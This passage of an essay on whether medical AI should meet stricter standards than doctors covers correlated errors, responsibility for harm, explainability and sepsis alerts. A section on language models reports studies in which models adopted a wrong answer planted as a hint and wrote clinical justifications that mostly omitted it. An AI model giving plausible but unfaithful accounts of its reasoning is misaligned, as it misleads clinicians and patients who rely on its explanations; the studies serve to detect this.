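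The assumption that doctors err independently is also too generous to them. Doctors learn from the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines, and if a guideline is wrong, thousands of them may make the same mistake. Even a weak link between their errors makes a big difference. For *n* decisions with error probability *p* and a correlation *ρ* between the errors in any two of them, the variance in the total number of errors is

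*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

Across a million decisions with a 1% error rate, the number of errors has a standard deviation of about 100 if errors are uncorrelated. A correlation of 0.01 between errors raises it to about 10,000.

An experiment in cancer diagnosis, *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), suggests how much people's errors overlap. Participants without AI were right 67.8% of the time. Combining their answers by majority vote raised accuracy to 70.5%, but it would have reached 75.6% if they had erred independently. Overlapping errors therefore removed about two-thirds of the benefit of voting. Doctors and AI both involve some shared error, but a single tool used everywhere involves more.

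### Whether a second tool would help

Hospitals could reduce the danger by using different tools, but Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, explain why they may not. A hospital that uses anything but the best tool will harm some patients unnecessarily, so every hospital has a moral reason to choose the same one. The tool with the most users may also collect the most data and improve fastest. Keeping a second system as a backup is expensive because the hospital has to connect it to its records and working routines. That money could have been spent directly on patients.

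Using different tools across hospitals also reduces accuracy. Suppose the best tool misses 8 of every 100 serious cases and the next best misses 9. If hospitals treating half of 100,000 serious cases used the second tool, 500 more cases would be missed than if every hospital used the best one. Whether protection against a widespread failure justifies those extra misses depends on how likely the failure is and whether the second tool would escape it.

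Several studies suggest that different AI models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models, mainly on general multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. People would probably also match more often than chance, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, their remaining errors may therefore become more alike.

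On medical tests too, different AI models often make the same mistakes. Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik (2026), in *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, put 100 questions to models from five companies, in English and in Turkish. The models answered 977 out of 1,000 correctly. Sixteen of the 23 errors came from just five questions, and on each of those, every model that erred chose the same wrong option. In the radiology study by Wind and colleagues, there were at least two questions that all 34 models got wrong. The team also grouped models into panels of three. When the models answered from memory, all three members of a panel gave the same wrong answer to an average of 5.9% of questions. The average model got 26.5% of questions wrong. If three such models had erred independently, all three would have been wrong on only about 1.9% of questions, and they would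 often have chosen different wrong answers.

*LiveMedBench* (2026), however, compares the 100 cases on which each model scored worst and finds little overlap between models. This may differ from multiple-choice results because multiple-choice questions offer every model the same tempting wrong answer, whereas LiveMedBench marks free responses to patients' queries. A hospital that wants a second tool as a safeguard should therefore test both tools on the intended task.

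A doctor may be a better backup for an AI model than a second model. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians and language models on 2,133 written cases. According to Amoei and colleagues, different models' errors were more like each other than like people's errors. Doctors are less help with the hardest cases. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), five AI systems all gave the wrong leading diagnosis in 8 of 150 primary care cases, and every physician who answered also got it wrong in 7 of those 8.

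Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital measure this overlap before it adopts a tool. Clinicians would record their own diagnoses, the model would assess the same patients, and reviewers would mark both against the correct answer. Their invented example has 1,000 patients.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

Of the 1,000 patients, the clinicians are wrong about 95 and the model about 75. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about roughly 7 patients (9.5% of 7.5% of 1,000), but both are wrong about 15, or 2.1 times as many. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a tool if this ratio is above 1.2.

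That test would be hard to use. The paper that proposes it calculates that a clinician and a model with fully independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 patients and 60% of audits with 20,000, because chance has a large effect on such small error counts. The number of errors that remain also matters more to patients than the ratio. If staff resolved every disagreement in the example correctly, errors would fall from 95 to 15 despite the overlap. They won't always do so, which is why a hospital should also measure how many errors remain when clinicians use the tool.

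When clinicians and AI models work together, their errors can become more alike. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases in which a model repeated all of a clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered after the clinician, but only 3% when it answered first. Models can also sway doctors. In a randomised trial, physicians who received incorrect AI recommendations became 14 to 18 percentage points less accurate, despite 20 hours of training about AI. To keep their judgements independent, the clinician should record a judgement before seeing the model's answer, and the model should not see the clinician's.

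### Correcting a fault once for everyone

A shared fault can at least be corrected for every hospital at once. If 10,000 doctors believe an outdated rule about a drug, someone has to reach and persuade each of them, whereas the maker of a tool that applies the same rule can replace the rule in a single update.

Some evidence suggests that such corrections work. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) turned models' past mistakes into test questions and found that newer versions passed several that older ones had failed. Wind and colleagues gave their 34 models short explanations of the relevant facts, written by clinicians. Every model improved, and average accuracy rose from 73.5% to 94.1%. But the clinicians knew the right answers when they wrote the explanations, so 94.1% is close to the highest accuracy that extra information could produce. When software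 looked up the facts on a radiology reference site instead, average accuracy was only 76.0%.

Easy correction also depends on someone finding the fault, and hospitals are poor at recording harm even when staff see it happen. It does nothing for patients already injured. A committee should give a manufacturer credit for easy correction only if someone regularly compares the tool's decisions with what later happened to patients, and if hospitals can stop using the tool within hours. With those arrangements, shared errors are a reason to expand a tool's use gradually, but a weak reason to demand a lower error rate than doctors have.

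### Who answers for the harm

When a doctor's mistake injures a patient, there is someone to blame. Rao (2025) writes in *The Guessing Machine* that Google's medical AI system AMIE, by contrast, "is not allowed to practice" because nobody would know whom to blame for its errors.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs explain how such a gap could arise. People are normally to blame for harm only if they knew, or should have known, that their actions might cause it. Engineers can't predict a system's strange errors, and investigating more thoroughly wouldn't have revealed them. Many people may also have contributed to the harm, since one company often builds a general model and another adapts it for medicine. But Rathkopf and Heinrichs don't think this excuses everyone. Engineers who test a system carelessly are to blame for the ordinary errors that better testing would have found, and anyone who hides the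 possibility of strange errors from patients is to blame for the harm that follows.

Sparrow and Hatherley doubt that AI creates any special gap in responsibility. Doctors constantly act without knowing what will happen, and people judge them by whether their decisions were reasonable given what they knew. If a patient has an allergic reaction that nobody could have foreseen, perhaps nobody did anything wrong. The same can be true when a generally reliable AI system fails unexpectedly. The designer is still responsible for how the system performs, the hospital and doctor for choosing to use it, and the doctor for acting on its output.

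This reply works well when a doctor decides whether to follow the tool. It works less well for an autonomous tool, because no doctor considers the individual patient. The hospital is still responsible for its decision to adopt the tool and for monitoring it, but a patient who asks "why did you do this to me?" may find that nobody made a decision about them. That is a loss even if the tool injures fewer people. Some patients of human medicine already experience it, when a series of small lapses by different staff harms them.

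Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard think this kind of responsibility is the lasting role of doctors. They argued this in the Annals of Internal Medicine in October 2026, in a piece quoted in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks, but argue that choosing a treatment has no single correct answer. Patients may have several illnesses at once, or want something different from what the trials measured, so good care may mean departing from the guideline, and someone must then answer for that choice. They describe the doctor's role as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty". They also argue that doctors who must answer for a result, and who expect to see the patient again, weigh the options differently from "a system with nothing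 to lose".

*AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, a review of AI in cancer care, makes a persuasive point about treatment choices. It describes systems that followed guidelines even when there were reasons not to for a particular patient. It also describes a study in which AI consistently recommended more aggressive treatment than teams of doctors, who more often considered quality of life. But the patient should decide how much risk to accept for a longer life, and a doctor who is willing to take responsibility for the decision may still not have understood what the patient wants.

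The claim that having a stake makes doctors choose better is more doubtful. BMJ Future Health (2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Following the tool could lead to unnecessary and harmful care, but overruling it exposes the doctor to blame if the tool is right. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that such doctors may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. The doctor therefore has a personal reason to order the biopsy even if the patient would be better off without it.

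Parsons and Rodman also say that a clinician truly owns a decision only when they still reason about it, a condition many supervised tools would fail. A doctor who approves 200 AI prescriptions in an hour signs all of them but reasons about very few. The hospital could blame the doctor, but patients would not get the careful thought that was supposed to justify that blame. Researchers quoted by Medical Economics call it a "no-win" situation when doctors are fully accountable for tools they may not fully understand. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association would divide responsibility between physicians, developers and health organisations.

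Injured patients may want an explanation and an apology as well as someone to blame. A program can produce the words of an apology, but Sparrow and Hatherley point out that guilt, shame and punishment make little sense for machines. A hospital can apologise for choosing the tool, and a named member of staff can meet the patient, explain what happened and report later on what has changed. A committee could require this for any autonomous tool. It could also adopt the American College of Physicians' position, as reported by epocrates, that autonomous AI should be rare, confined to simple, low-risk decisions, and always allow a clinician to be brought in.

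Rathkopf and Heinrichs recommend paying injured patients without first identifying a guilty party, while investigators separately pursue anyone who behaved badly. If a tool seriously injures 2 in every 100,000 patients and the average payment is $500,000, a charge of $10 per use would cover the payments. Making the manufacturer pay a charge that rises and falls with the number of injuries would also give it a reason to make the tool safer. A taxpayer-funded scheme would compensate patients just as well but would lack that incentive.

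Such a scheme would treat people injured by AI better than many people injured by doctors, who generally have to prove that their care was substandard. It would be fairer to extend the scheme to everyone. In the meantime, the difficulty of assigning blame is a poor reason to demand fewer errors from AI than from doctors. If doctors seriously harm 12 patients in 100,000 and a tool harms 8, rejecting the tool because nobody could be blamed for those 8 injuries would mean 4 more people seriously harmed per 100,000 patients.

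### Short track records

Most AI tools are new, but a new doctor has trained in much the same way as colleagues with long records, and can see only a limited number of patients before someone notices a problem. A tool could assess 100,000 people in its first month. This puts many people at risk quickly, but it also produces evidence quickly, so a tool can soon have a larger record than any doctor's if hospitals track the results. Some harm takes time to appear, however. If a tool misses slow-growing cancers, following a few thousand patients for five years will reveal more about those misses than a million scans in the first month.

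Uncertainty about a new tool, including uncertainty from a short record, is a reason to start with a limited number of patients rather than to demand a lower error rate. It would be reasonable to treat new surgical techniques and new drugs the same way, since they also have short records.

### Frequent updates

Manufacturers may change a model before anyone has finished studying it. Gündoğdu Öğütlü and colleagues tested their five models over two days in February 2026 and published the results in September. A hospital that bought one of those products after reading the paper might get a different version from the one tested.

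An update can make care worse even if it makes the model more accurate. In the example of 1,000 patients, the model erred on 75, and on 15 of those the clinician erred too. Suppose a new version errs on only 65 patients but shares 30 of those errors with the clinician. The number of errors that neither catches has then doubled. Amoei and colleagues call this "complementarity drift" and recommend a new audit after any significant version change. They admit that these audits will be hardest where updates are frequent. If an audit takes three months and the manufacturer updates the model every month, the hospital will never be using a version it has checked.

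Human medicine also changes as doctors retire, forget things and pick up new habits, and a hospital rarely measures its error rate again when it hires new staff. But those changes affect one doctor at a time, while an update to an AI tool can change every decision it makes overnight. However, a hospital can compare the old and new versions of the software on the same stored cases, which it can't do with last year's doctors and this year's. A committee could therefore approve a particular version and let the hospital keep it until the next one passes the same test. If the new version is better, patients miss out while it is being tested, so the test should be quick for small changes and more thorough for large ones.

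### Commercial motives

A company that sells a diagnostic tool profits when hospitals use it, whether or not patients benefit. Doctors have financial interests too. A doctor paid per procedure has a reason to recommend more procedures, and Sparrow and Hatherley list conflicts of interest among the reasons patients are no longer at the center of medical attention. A profit motive alone therefore can't justify a stricter standard for AI.

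Scale again makes some difference, because a manufacturer that sets its software to recommend more scans affects the patients of every doctor who uses it, while a doctor who orders unnecessary scans affects only their own. Sparrow and Hatherley also warn that a company with the only good tool for a task could use hospitals' dependence on it to make demands over its price or future development. The company usually knows more about the tool's failures than its customers do, and it may also use its contracts to protect itself. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the American Medical Association's liability framework targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which can make the buyer cover the seller's losses.

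A lower permitted error rate would help little if the manufacturer also ran the tests. Hospitals have the most power to insist on independent testing before they sign a contract. Amoei and colleagues advise them to demand evidence of how the tool fails, the right to run it silently on their own patients before anyone acts on its output, and access to the logs needed to find its mistakes later.

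## Whether AI must explain itself when doctors often cannot

A committee may know how often a tool errs and still reject it because nobody can say why it reaches a particular answer. Much medical AI relies on deep neural networks, which learn by adjusting a very large number of numerical weights until their output fits the training examples. The designers can describe the training, but they usually can't use the finished weights to explain a particular answer. Philosophers call such a system opaque, or a black box, and most of the debate about double standards concerns this opacity.

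Some laws already demand a degree of transparency, but philosophers disagree about whether they should. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt, 2024) reviewed 44 papers that took an explicit position on whether medical decision software must be explainable. Seventeen said it must. The other 27 opposed a general requirement, though ten of those said the need might depend on the setting. These counts are weak evidence of who is right, partly because a few people wrote several of the papers. But the review shows that the two sides often disagree about facts, such as whether explainable models are less accurate, and research could settle some of those disagreements.

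### Medicine without explanations

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case against requiring medical AI to explain itself. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they are still unsure how lithium steadies mood. They used both drugs because they had evidence that patients got better. London adds that a plausible explanation can do harm. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because their theory of breast cancer implied that removing more tissue would stop it returning, until trials showed that the theory was wrong. An experienced doctor may also weigh a patient's age, other illnesses and a general impression without being able to say how. London therefore wants proof that a tool is accurate at a specific task, and would restrict it to that task.

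Unexplained AI tools are only partly comparable to drugs whose mechanism is unknown. A doctor who can't explain how lithium works can still explain that a particular patient should take it because they have bipolar disorder and lithium helped people with that disorder in trials. The patient can dispute the diagnosis or ask another doctor to check it. Someone who receives an unexplained cancer alert knows only that the tool flagged them, and has no independent way to check whether it should have.

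Drugs also usually have much better evidence behind them than AI devices do. London's argument supports using opaque tools that have passed good trials, but few AI devices are known to have been through one.

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion from research on how people make decisions. People readily explain their decisions, but they often make up the reasons afterwards and may not know what really influenced them. Nobody asks a judge or a doctor to describe their brain activity, so Zerilli and colleagues think it is unrealistic to insist on seeing the inner workings of software. They would ask AI for the kind of explanation people give each other, such as which factors counted most or what would have changed the decision. For a chest scan, that might be "the tool would not have flagged this lump if it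 had been 4 millimetres wide instead of 9". They would hold people and machines to the same standard of transparency, and demand more from both when more is at stake.

### The case for asking more of software

Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard. Their first argument has four steps:

1. People should make decisions that seriously affect others as transparent as they can at a reasonable cost. Zerilli and colleagues accept this.
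2. Engineers can inspect and change a program's design far more easily than anyone can inspect or change a brain, so more transparency is feasible for software.
3. Because people control the design, they are also more responsible for what the software does than for what another person decides.
4. People should therefore ask for more transparency from software by default, unless the cost is too high, for example because it would keep a valuable but opaque tool out of use.

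They illustrate the value of design information with the crash of a Boeing 737 Max that killed 189 people. A faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high, and an automatic system pushed it down. To prevent another crash, engineers needed to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor. The everyday explanation, that the system "believed" the plane was climbing, omits this. A hospital might similarly need to know that a sepsis alarm depends almost entirely on one blood test.

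Günther and Kasirzadeh's second argument is that some networks' outputs have no reasons that people could express in everyday terms. A network that recognises dogs may depend on a mathematical combination of pixel values that matches nothing people have a word for. Another program can generate an approximate explanation in familiar terms, but people may be unable to check whether it matches what the network computed. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people must then rely on information about the network's design.

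Both arguments are better reasons to inform engineers and regulators than to explain each result to a patient. A description of the network and its training data might help an investigator find out why a tool failed at one hospital, but a patient could not learn from it why the tool had flagged their scan.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people may be as opaque as software but argues that their opacity is less dangerous, because human minds work in broadly similar ways and change slowly, while AI systems differ from one another and change fast. This concern, which is close to the worry about strange errors, is a good reason to distrust a system that nobody has tested widely. It is a weaker reason to require explanations, since Hill also warns that a plausible explanation can hide what a system is really doing. A committee that shares this concern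 would do better to require tests at several hospitals, repeated after updates.

Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *Relative explainability and double standards in medical decision-making*, take a position between the two camps. They reject the "absolute" view that AI must be explainable whatever doctors do, and instead compare AI's explainability with the explanations doctors actually give. In an ideal diagnosis, a doctor would reason from established causes to the patient's symptoms. In practice, doctors short of time make educated guesses and use heuristics, rules of thumb that ignore some of the available information. A doctor who orders a scan for everyone over 50 with a certain symptom can explain the rule, but can't use it to explain why one of those patients has cancer. Kempt and colleagues think it would be unfair to reject AI for falling short of an ideal that doctors don't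 reach either.

They would still ask somewhat more of AI, because a doctor chooses a heuristic and can drop it when it seems to give the wrong answer. A doctor can't so easily set aside an AI tool that produces the data the diagnosis depends on, so it is harder to hold the doctor responsible for the tool's mistakes. This argument is less convincing when the doctor can order another test or ask a colleague, but the problem is real if nobody else reads the scan.

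Kempt and colleagues propose that regulators certify a tool mainly on its tested performance, as they do with drugs, and that the manufacturer supply information doctors and patients can use, like the leaflet in a packet of medicine. To be certified, a tool would have to perform better than people. They reserve the term "double standard" for undue demands, so they don't apply it to their own proposal, but AI would still have to meet stricter requirements than doctors do. The proposal also shifts much of the extra demand from explanation to accuracy.

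### When tested accuracy is enough

Holm (2023) contrasts two views in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*. On the Explanation View, a doctor may use an opaque system's output only with an explanation of why the system produced it. On the Validation View, passing the safety and reliability tests that apply to drugs and devices is enough. Holm sides with the Explanation View for decisions that doctors and patients should make together, but accepts that testing alone may be enough for some others.

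Holm's main example comes from Bjerring and Busch's *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*. An opaque system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor can tell her that the system is accurate and what side effects to expect, but not why this operation is more likely to succeed than the alternatives. Holm thinks the patient therefore lacks the information she needs to share in the decision.

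She does need more than an accuracy score, including how likely the cancer is to return after each operation, how certain those figures are, and what living with the results would be like. Much of this is information about the treatments rather than the software, and her doctor could get it from trials or from a tool that estimated each treatment's outcome instead of only ranking them. Holm also points out that no statistical output can settle the decision, which depends on her values, and an explanation of the network wouldn't supply those either. An explanation becomes much more important if the trials favour a smaller operation, because the doctor then needs to know what the system found in her case that would justify departing from the trial evidence.

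The explanations that AI tools provide also have limits. A heat map colours the parts of a scan that most affected a tool's output. But if the colour covers a lump, the doctor still doesn't know which feature of the lump mattered, and will probably assume it was one they had already noticed. Holm replies that a simplified explanation can still be useful, just as the ideal gas law is useful although it doesn't describe real gases exactly. The comparison is fair, but scientists know when they can trust the gas law. Researchers still have to validate explanations of AI in the same way, as Holm accepts.

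According to Freyer and colleagues, some critics of these after-the-fact explanations stop asking for explanations, while others would allow only models simple enough for people to understand directly. Suppose an opaque tool detects 92 of 100 cancers and a simple one detects 88. If doctors acted on every alert, they would miss 4 more cancers with the simple tool. But if they acted on 80% of the opaque tool's alerts and 90% of the simple tool's, they would follow up about 74 cancers with the opaque tool and 79 with the simple one. Doctors might also act on more false alarms if those came with reasons, so a hospital should measure what its doctors do with each tool before choosing.

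The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure argues for explanation on political grounds, saying that citizens are owed reasons for decisions that affect their vital interests. Institutions such as courts and review boards compensate when individual people reason badly, but Maclure argues that opaque AI has no equivalent. Da Silva replies that citizens are owed good reasons for allowing a tool and a chance to challenge decisions, and that neither requires an account of how the tool works. Trials, regulators and professional guidelines already provide such reasons for drugs and could do the same for AI. Da Silva still wants stronger checks before and after a tool goes on sale, and mainly defends opaque tools that pose a lower risk. Da Silva's reply is a good answer to someone who asks why a health service uses a tool at all, but it doesn't help a patient who thinks the tool has made a mistake about them.

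### Whether language models give their real reasons

Much of this debate concerned software that gives no reasons, whereas a chatbot will explain any answer in ordinary language. But *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a model's medical justifications can seem convincing without being faithful, that is, without reflecting what produced the answer.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 questions like those in the US medical licensing exam. One experiment added a hint stating that a wrong option was correct.

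| Model | Correct without a hint | Chose the wrong option in the hint |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 74% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% |

Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of the cases. The other two models' explanations almost never did, so a doctor would have read a medical argument for an answer that the model had probably chosen because of the hint. This is strong evidence that the explanations were unfaithful. The models' answers hardly changed in a subtler test, where the correct options in the example questions were always in the same position.

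The team also removed the steps of each model's stated reasoning from the question, one at a time, and only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test on six models, most of them small or older, using 150 questions. Removing a clinical fact that a model had named as a basis for its answer changed the answer 23.3% of the time (21% for correct answers and 40% for wrong ones). Bolla and colleagues suspect that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and then justify them in clinical language.

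The removal tests are weaker evidence than the hint tests. If a patient has three findings and any two are enough for the diagnosis, removing one should not change the answer, even if the model used all three. Easy questions probably contain more of these spare clues, which could explain why correct answers looked less faithful. An unsure model may also change its answer because someone asks again. Researchers could correct for this by repeating the original question unchanged and subtracting how often the answer changes.

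Neither study gave doctors the same tests. Doctors can follow bad hints too, including incorrect recommendations from AI. A fair comparison would also record whether doctors mention such a recommendation when they explain their decisions.

Checking that an explanation is medically correct does not show that it is faithful. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that to test faithfulness, researchers have to change something and see whether the answer changes, and that no marking scheme yet does this for free-text reasoning about a patient's care over time. A committee should therefore not count a fluent explanation as a safeguard until someone has tested it this way. The test should use the version the hospital would buy, since newer models have replaced the three that Afolabi and colleagues studied.

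### A patient challenges a cancer alert

Suppose a hospital uses a tool that reads chest scans and gives each lung nodule, or small lump, a risk score. In testing, 40 of every 100 patients with a certain high score had cancer. A patient who had pneumonia last month gets that score, and the hospital recommends a biopsy. The patient thinks the infection caused the nodule and wants to challenge the score, but the tool gives no reasons for it.

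Testing the AI provides most of the information the patient needs to give consent. The doctor can say that the chance of cancer is about 40% and describe the risks of a biopsy and of waiting for another scan. But the patient reasonably asks whether the 40% applies to someone who has just had pneumonia.

Suppose the tool uses only the scan, and a recent chest infection was present in 4 of the 40 patients with cancer and 24 of the 60 without. Then 4 of the 28 recently infected patients had cancer, so this patient's chance is about 14%. If the tool had already taken the pneumonia into account, the chance would still be 40%, and lowering it would count the infection twice. The patient might choose a biopsy at 40% and a second scan at 14%. To give the right figure, the doctor has to know what information the tool used. The manufacturer can disclose this even if nobody can explain how the network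 combines that information.

Explanations can be more useful for catching errors. From the test results, the hospital can expect 60 false alarms among every 100 patients with this score, but it can't tell whether this patient is one of them. If a heat map highlighted a metal clip from an old operation instead of the nodule, a radiologist would have good reason to doubt the alert.

An explanation can also reveal a fault that ordinary accuracy tests miss. The computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The prediction matched the records because hospitals had been sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide who could safely go home might have sent home some of its most vulnerable patients. London replies that the model was accurate about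 deaths under existing care, and that using it for another purpose would have been the mistake. That is true, but further tests on the same kind of records would only have confirmed the prediction, and a trial might have exposed the danger by harming patients. Developers therefore have a strong reason to look for explanations before a tool reaches patients, even if those explanations are too technical or rough to help at the bedside.

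Reasons give the patient something to dispute in an appeal, but an explanation that doesn't reflect how the tool produced its result can lead everyone to examine the wrong feature. Suppose the hospital adds a language model that attributes the alert to the nodule's irregular edge, and a radiologist finds that the edge is smooth. If the edge never affected the score, that finding is no reason to think the alert was wrong, even though it seems to decide the appeal in the patient's favor.

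The hospital could learn more by correcting any mistakes in the data and running the tool again. Suppose the tool had compared the scan with another patient's earlier scan, and the alert disappeared once staff supplied the right one. The patient would then have a good case even if no one could explain the network. The hospital could also have a radiologist who hadn't seen the alert read the scan, and let that radiologist withdraw the recommendation, though the radiologist may be wrong too.

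Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm (a different Holm from the one associated with the two views) call for AI that patients can contest. As Freyer and colleagues describe it, to challenge a tool, patients would need enough information about its use of data, possible biases, performance and role in the decision. Most of this information comes from testing and record-keeping and doesn't require anyone to explain how the network works.

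A right to challenge alerts does not help patients whose cancer the tool misses, because they never receive an alert and have no reason to ask for an explanation. The hospital can protect them only by measuring how many cancers the tool misses and following up some of the people it clears.

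## When a less accurate AI tool may be acceptable

Missing more cases than doctors do would usually be a reason to reject an AI tool, but Mainz and colleagues think that speed or low cost can sometimes make up for the extra misses. They consider tools that diagnose deadly diseases and act without a clinician, which makes their view harder to defend.

### Speed and the sepsis example

The argument from speed holds only if a slow decision would have severe consequences and the harm from unnecessary treatment is acceptable compared with the harm from late treatment or none. Mainz and colleagues think both conditions are often met for sepsis, in which an infection leads to life-threatening organ damage. They cite Sepsis Watch, a tool that predicts sepsis a median of five hours before it becomes clinically apparent, and research suggesting that each hour of delay raises the risk of death by roughly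 8%.

In one example, 100 hospital patients develop sepsis. Doctors diagnose 90 of them correctly, but 15 patients die, including 10 whose correct diagnosis came too late. An AI system diagnoses only 80 correctly, but it acts earlier. All 80 survive, and 10 of the other 20 die.

These numbers are inconsistent. The paper gives the AI 10 false positives and 10 false negatives. But if all 100 patients have sepsis, there can be no false positives, and a tool that is right in 80 cases must have missed 20. The example would be consistent if only 50 of the 100 patients had sepsis and every missed case were fatal.

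| | Doctors | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis found, patient survives | 35 | 40 |
| Sepsis found too late, patient dies | 10 | 0 |
| Sepsis missed, patient dies | 5 | 10 |
| No sepsis, treated by mistake | 5 | 10 |
| No sepsis, correctly left alone | 45 | 40 |
| **Correct diagnoses** | **90** | **80** |
| **Deaths** | **15** | **10** |

Although the AI makes twice as many errors of each type, five fewer patients die. A less accurate tool can therefore save more lives if it acts soon enough.

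### Where the advantage disappears

The assumption most generous to the AI is that nobody dies after an early diagnosis. In the example, 10 of the 45 patients doctors diagnose die, or 22%, as do the 5 they miss. The 10 patients the AI misses also die, so it matches the doctors' total of 15 deaths if 5 of the 40 it diagnoses die, or 12.5%. Early treatment therefore has to cut the death rate among diagnosed patients by more than 44% for the AI to come out ahead.

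A five-hour lead may not achieve that. If each hour of delay multiplies the risk of death by 1.08, treating patients five hours sooner divides it by 1.08⁵, or about 1.47. The risk then falls from 22% to 15%, so about 6 of the 40 diagnosed patients die. That brings the AI's total to 16 deaths, one more than the doctors'. The AI would need a lead of about seven and a half hours to match the doctors' total. If "8%" instead means eight percentage points an hour, five hours is more than enough and the example works as written. The result depends on which meaning is intended, and Mainz and colleagues don't specify.

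The AI tool can also lose its advantage by missing more patients. Even if early treatment saved everyone who received it, the tool would have no advantage once it missed 15 of the 50 patients.

A hospital can avoid much of this trade-off by having doctors keep checking for sepsis themselves, since they may later recognise cases the tool missed. If doctors find 9 of the 10 patients it missed, and 2 of those 9 die because treatment came late, the total is 9 deaths, including the one patient nobody diagnosed and the 6 who die despite early treatment. That compares with 15 deaths for doctors alone and 16 for the AI alone. The real total would probably be higher, since cases the tool misses may be hard for doctors too, and doctors may look less carefully if they expect a warning. But a tool that adds to doctors' work can be much less accurate than they are and still save lives, which is harder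 for a tool that replaces them.

### How sepsis alerts perform in hospitals

Hospitals mostly use sepsis software in this supporting role. One of the most widely used tools is the Epic Sepsis Model, from the medical records company Epic Systems. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that an early version did no better than a coin toss when it had only data from before patients received tests or treatment. Its predictions may have depended on tests that doctors ordered because they already suspected sepsis. If so, it was no faster than the doctors, and speed could not compensate for its errors.

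The second version is better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied it in 227,091 hospital encounters, 3.3% of which involved sepsis, at four US health systems. They set the alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of the cases. Its correct alerts came before clinicians' first sign of suspicion, such as an order for antibiotics, by a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site. The 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. Those patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan, so the model caught about 42% of the total there.

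Between 74% and 87% of the patients the sepsis tool flagged did not have sepsis. If 33 of 1,000 patients had sepsis, a tool with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity would correctly flag 20 patients and wrongly flag 97. That is nearly five false alerts for each correct one, whereas the philosophers' example has four correct alerts for each false one. Staff may see an even worse ratio because the software keeps rescoring the same patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) counted each prediction separately and found about 24 false alerts for every true one, enough to make staff stop paying attention.

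An early alert also helps only if someone treats the patient sooner. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised trial in Thailand in which an alert raised the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median wait fell only from 50 minutes to 46. In another trial, an alert that also notified a pharmacist cut the median wait from 3.0 hours to 2.3. At 8% an hour, that would reduce deaths by about 5%. Staff in both trials were already treating sepsis fairly quickly, so an alert might save more time on an ordinary ward at night.

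Most of the evidence that machine-learning alerts prevent deaths comes from non-randomised studies. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on alerts from the TREWS system within three hours than when they didn't. But clinicians may have acted faster on some patients for reasons that also affected survival. A San Diego study found a drop of 1.9 points, but as Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024) notes, a tool that finds milder cases of sepsis lowers the death rate among sepsis patients even if it saves nobody.

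*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) avoids that problem by counting deaths among all inpatients. After one health system switched on Epic's model, 1.21% of inpatients died, compared with a predicted 1.82%. Antibiotic use was also lower than predicted, which is evidence against the worry about false alarms. But the drop in deaths looks too large to be due to the alert alone, so something else probably changed as well. In the hospitals that Wong and colleagues studied, patients with sepsis accounted for 46% of inpatient deaths. If the share was similar here, the alert would have had to prevent about seven in ten sepsis deaths to cut total deaths by a third.

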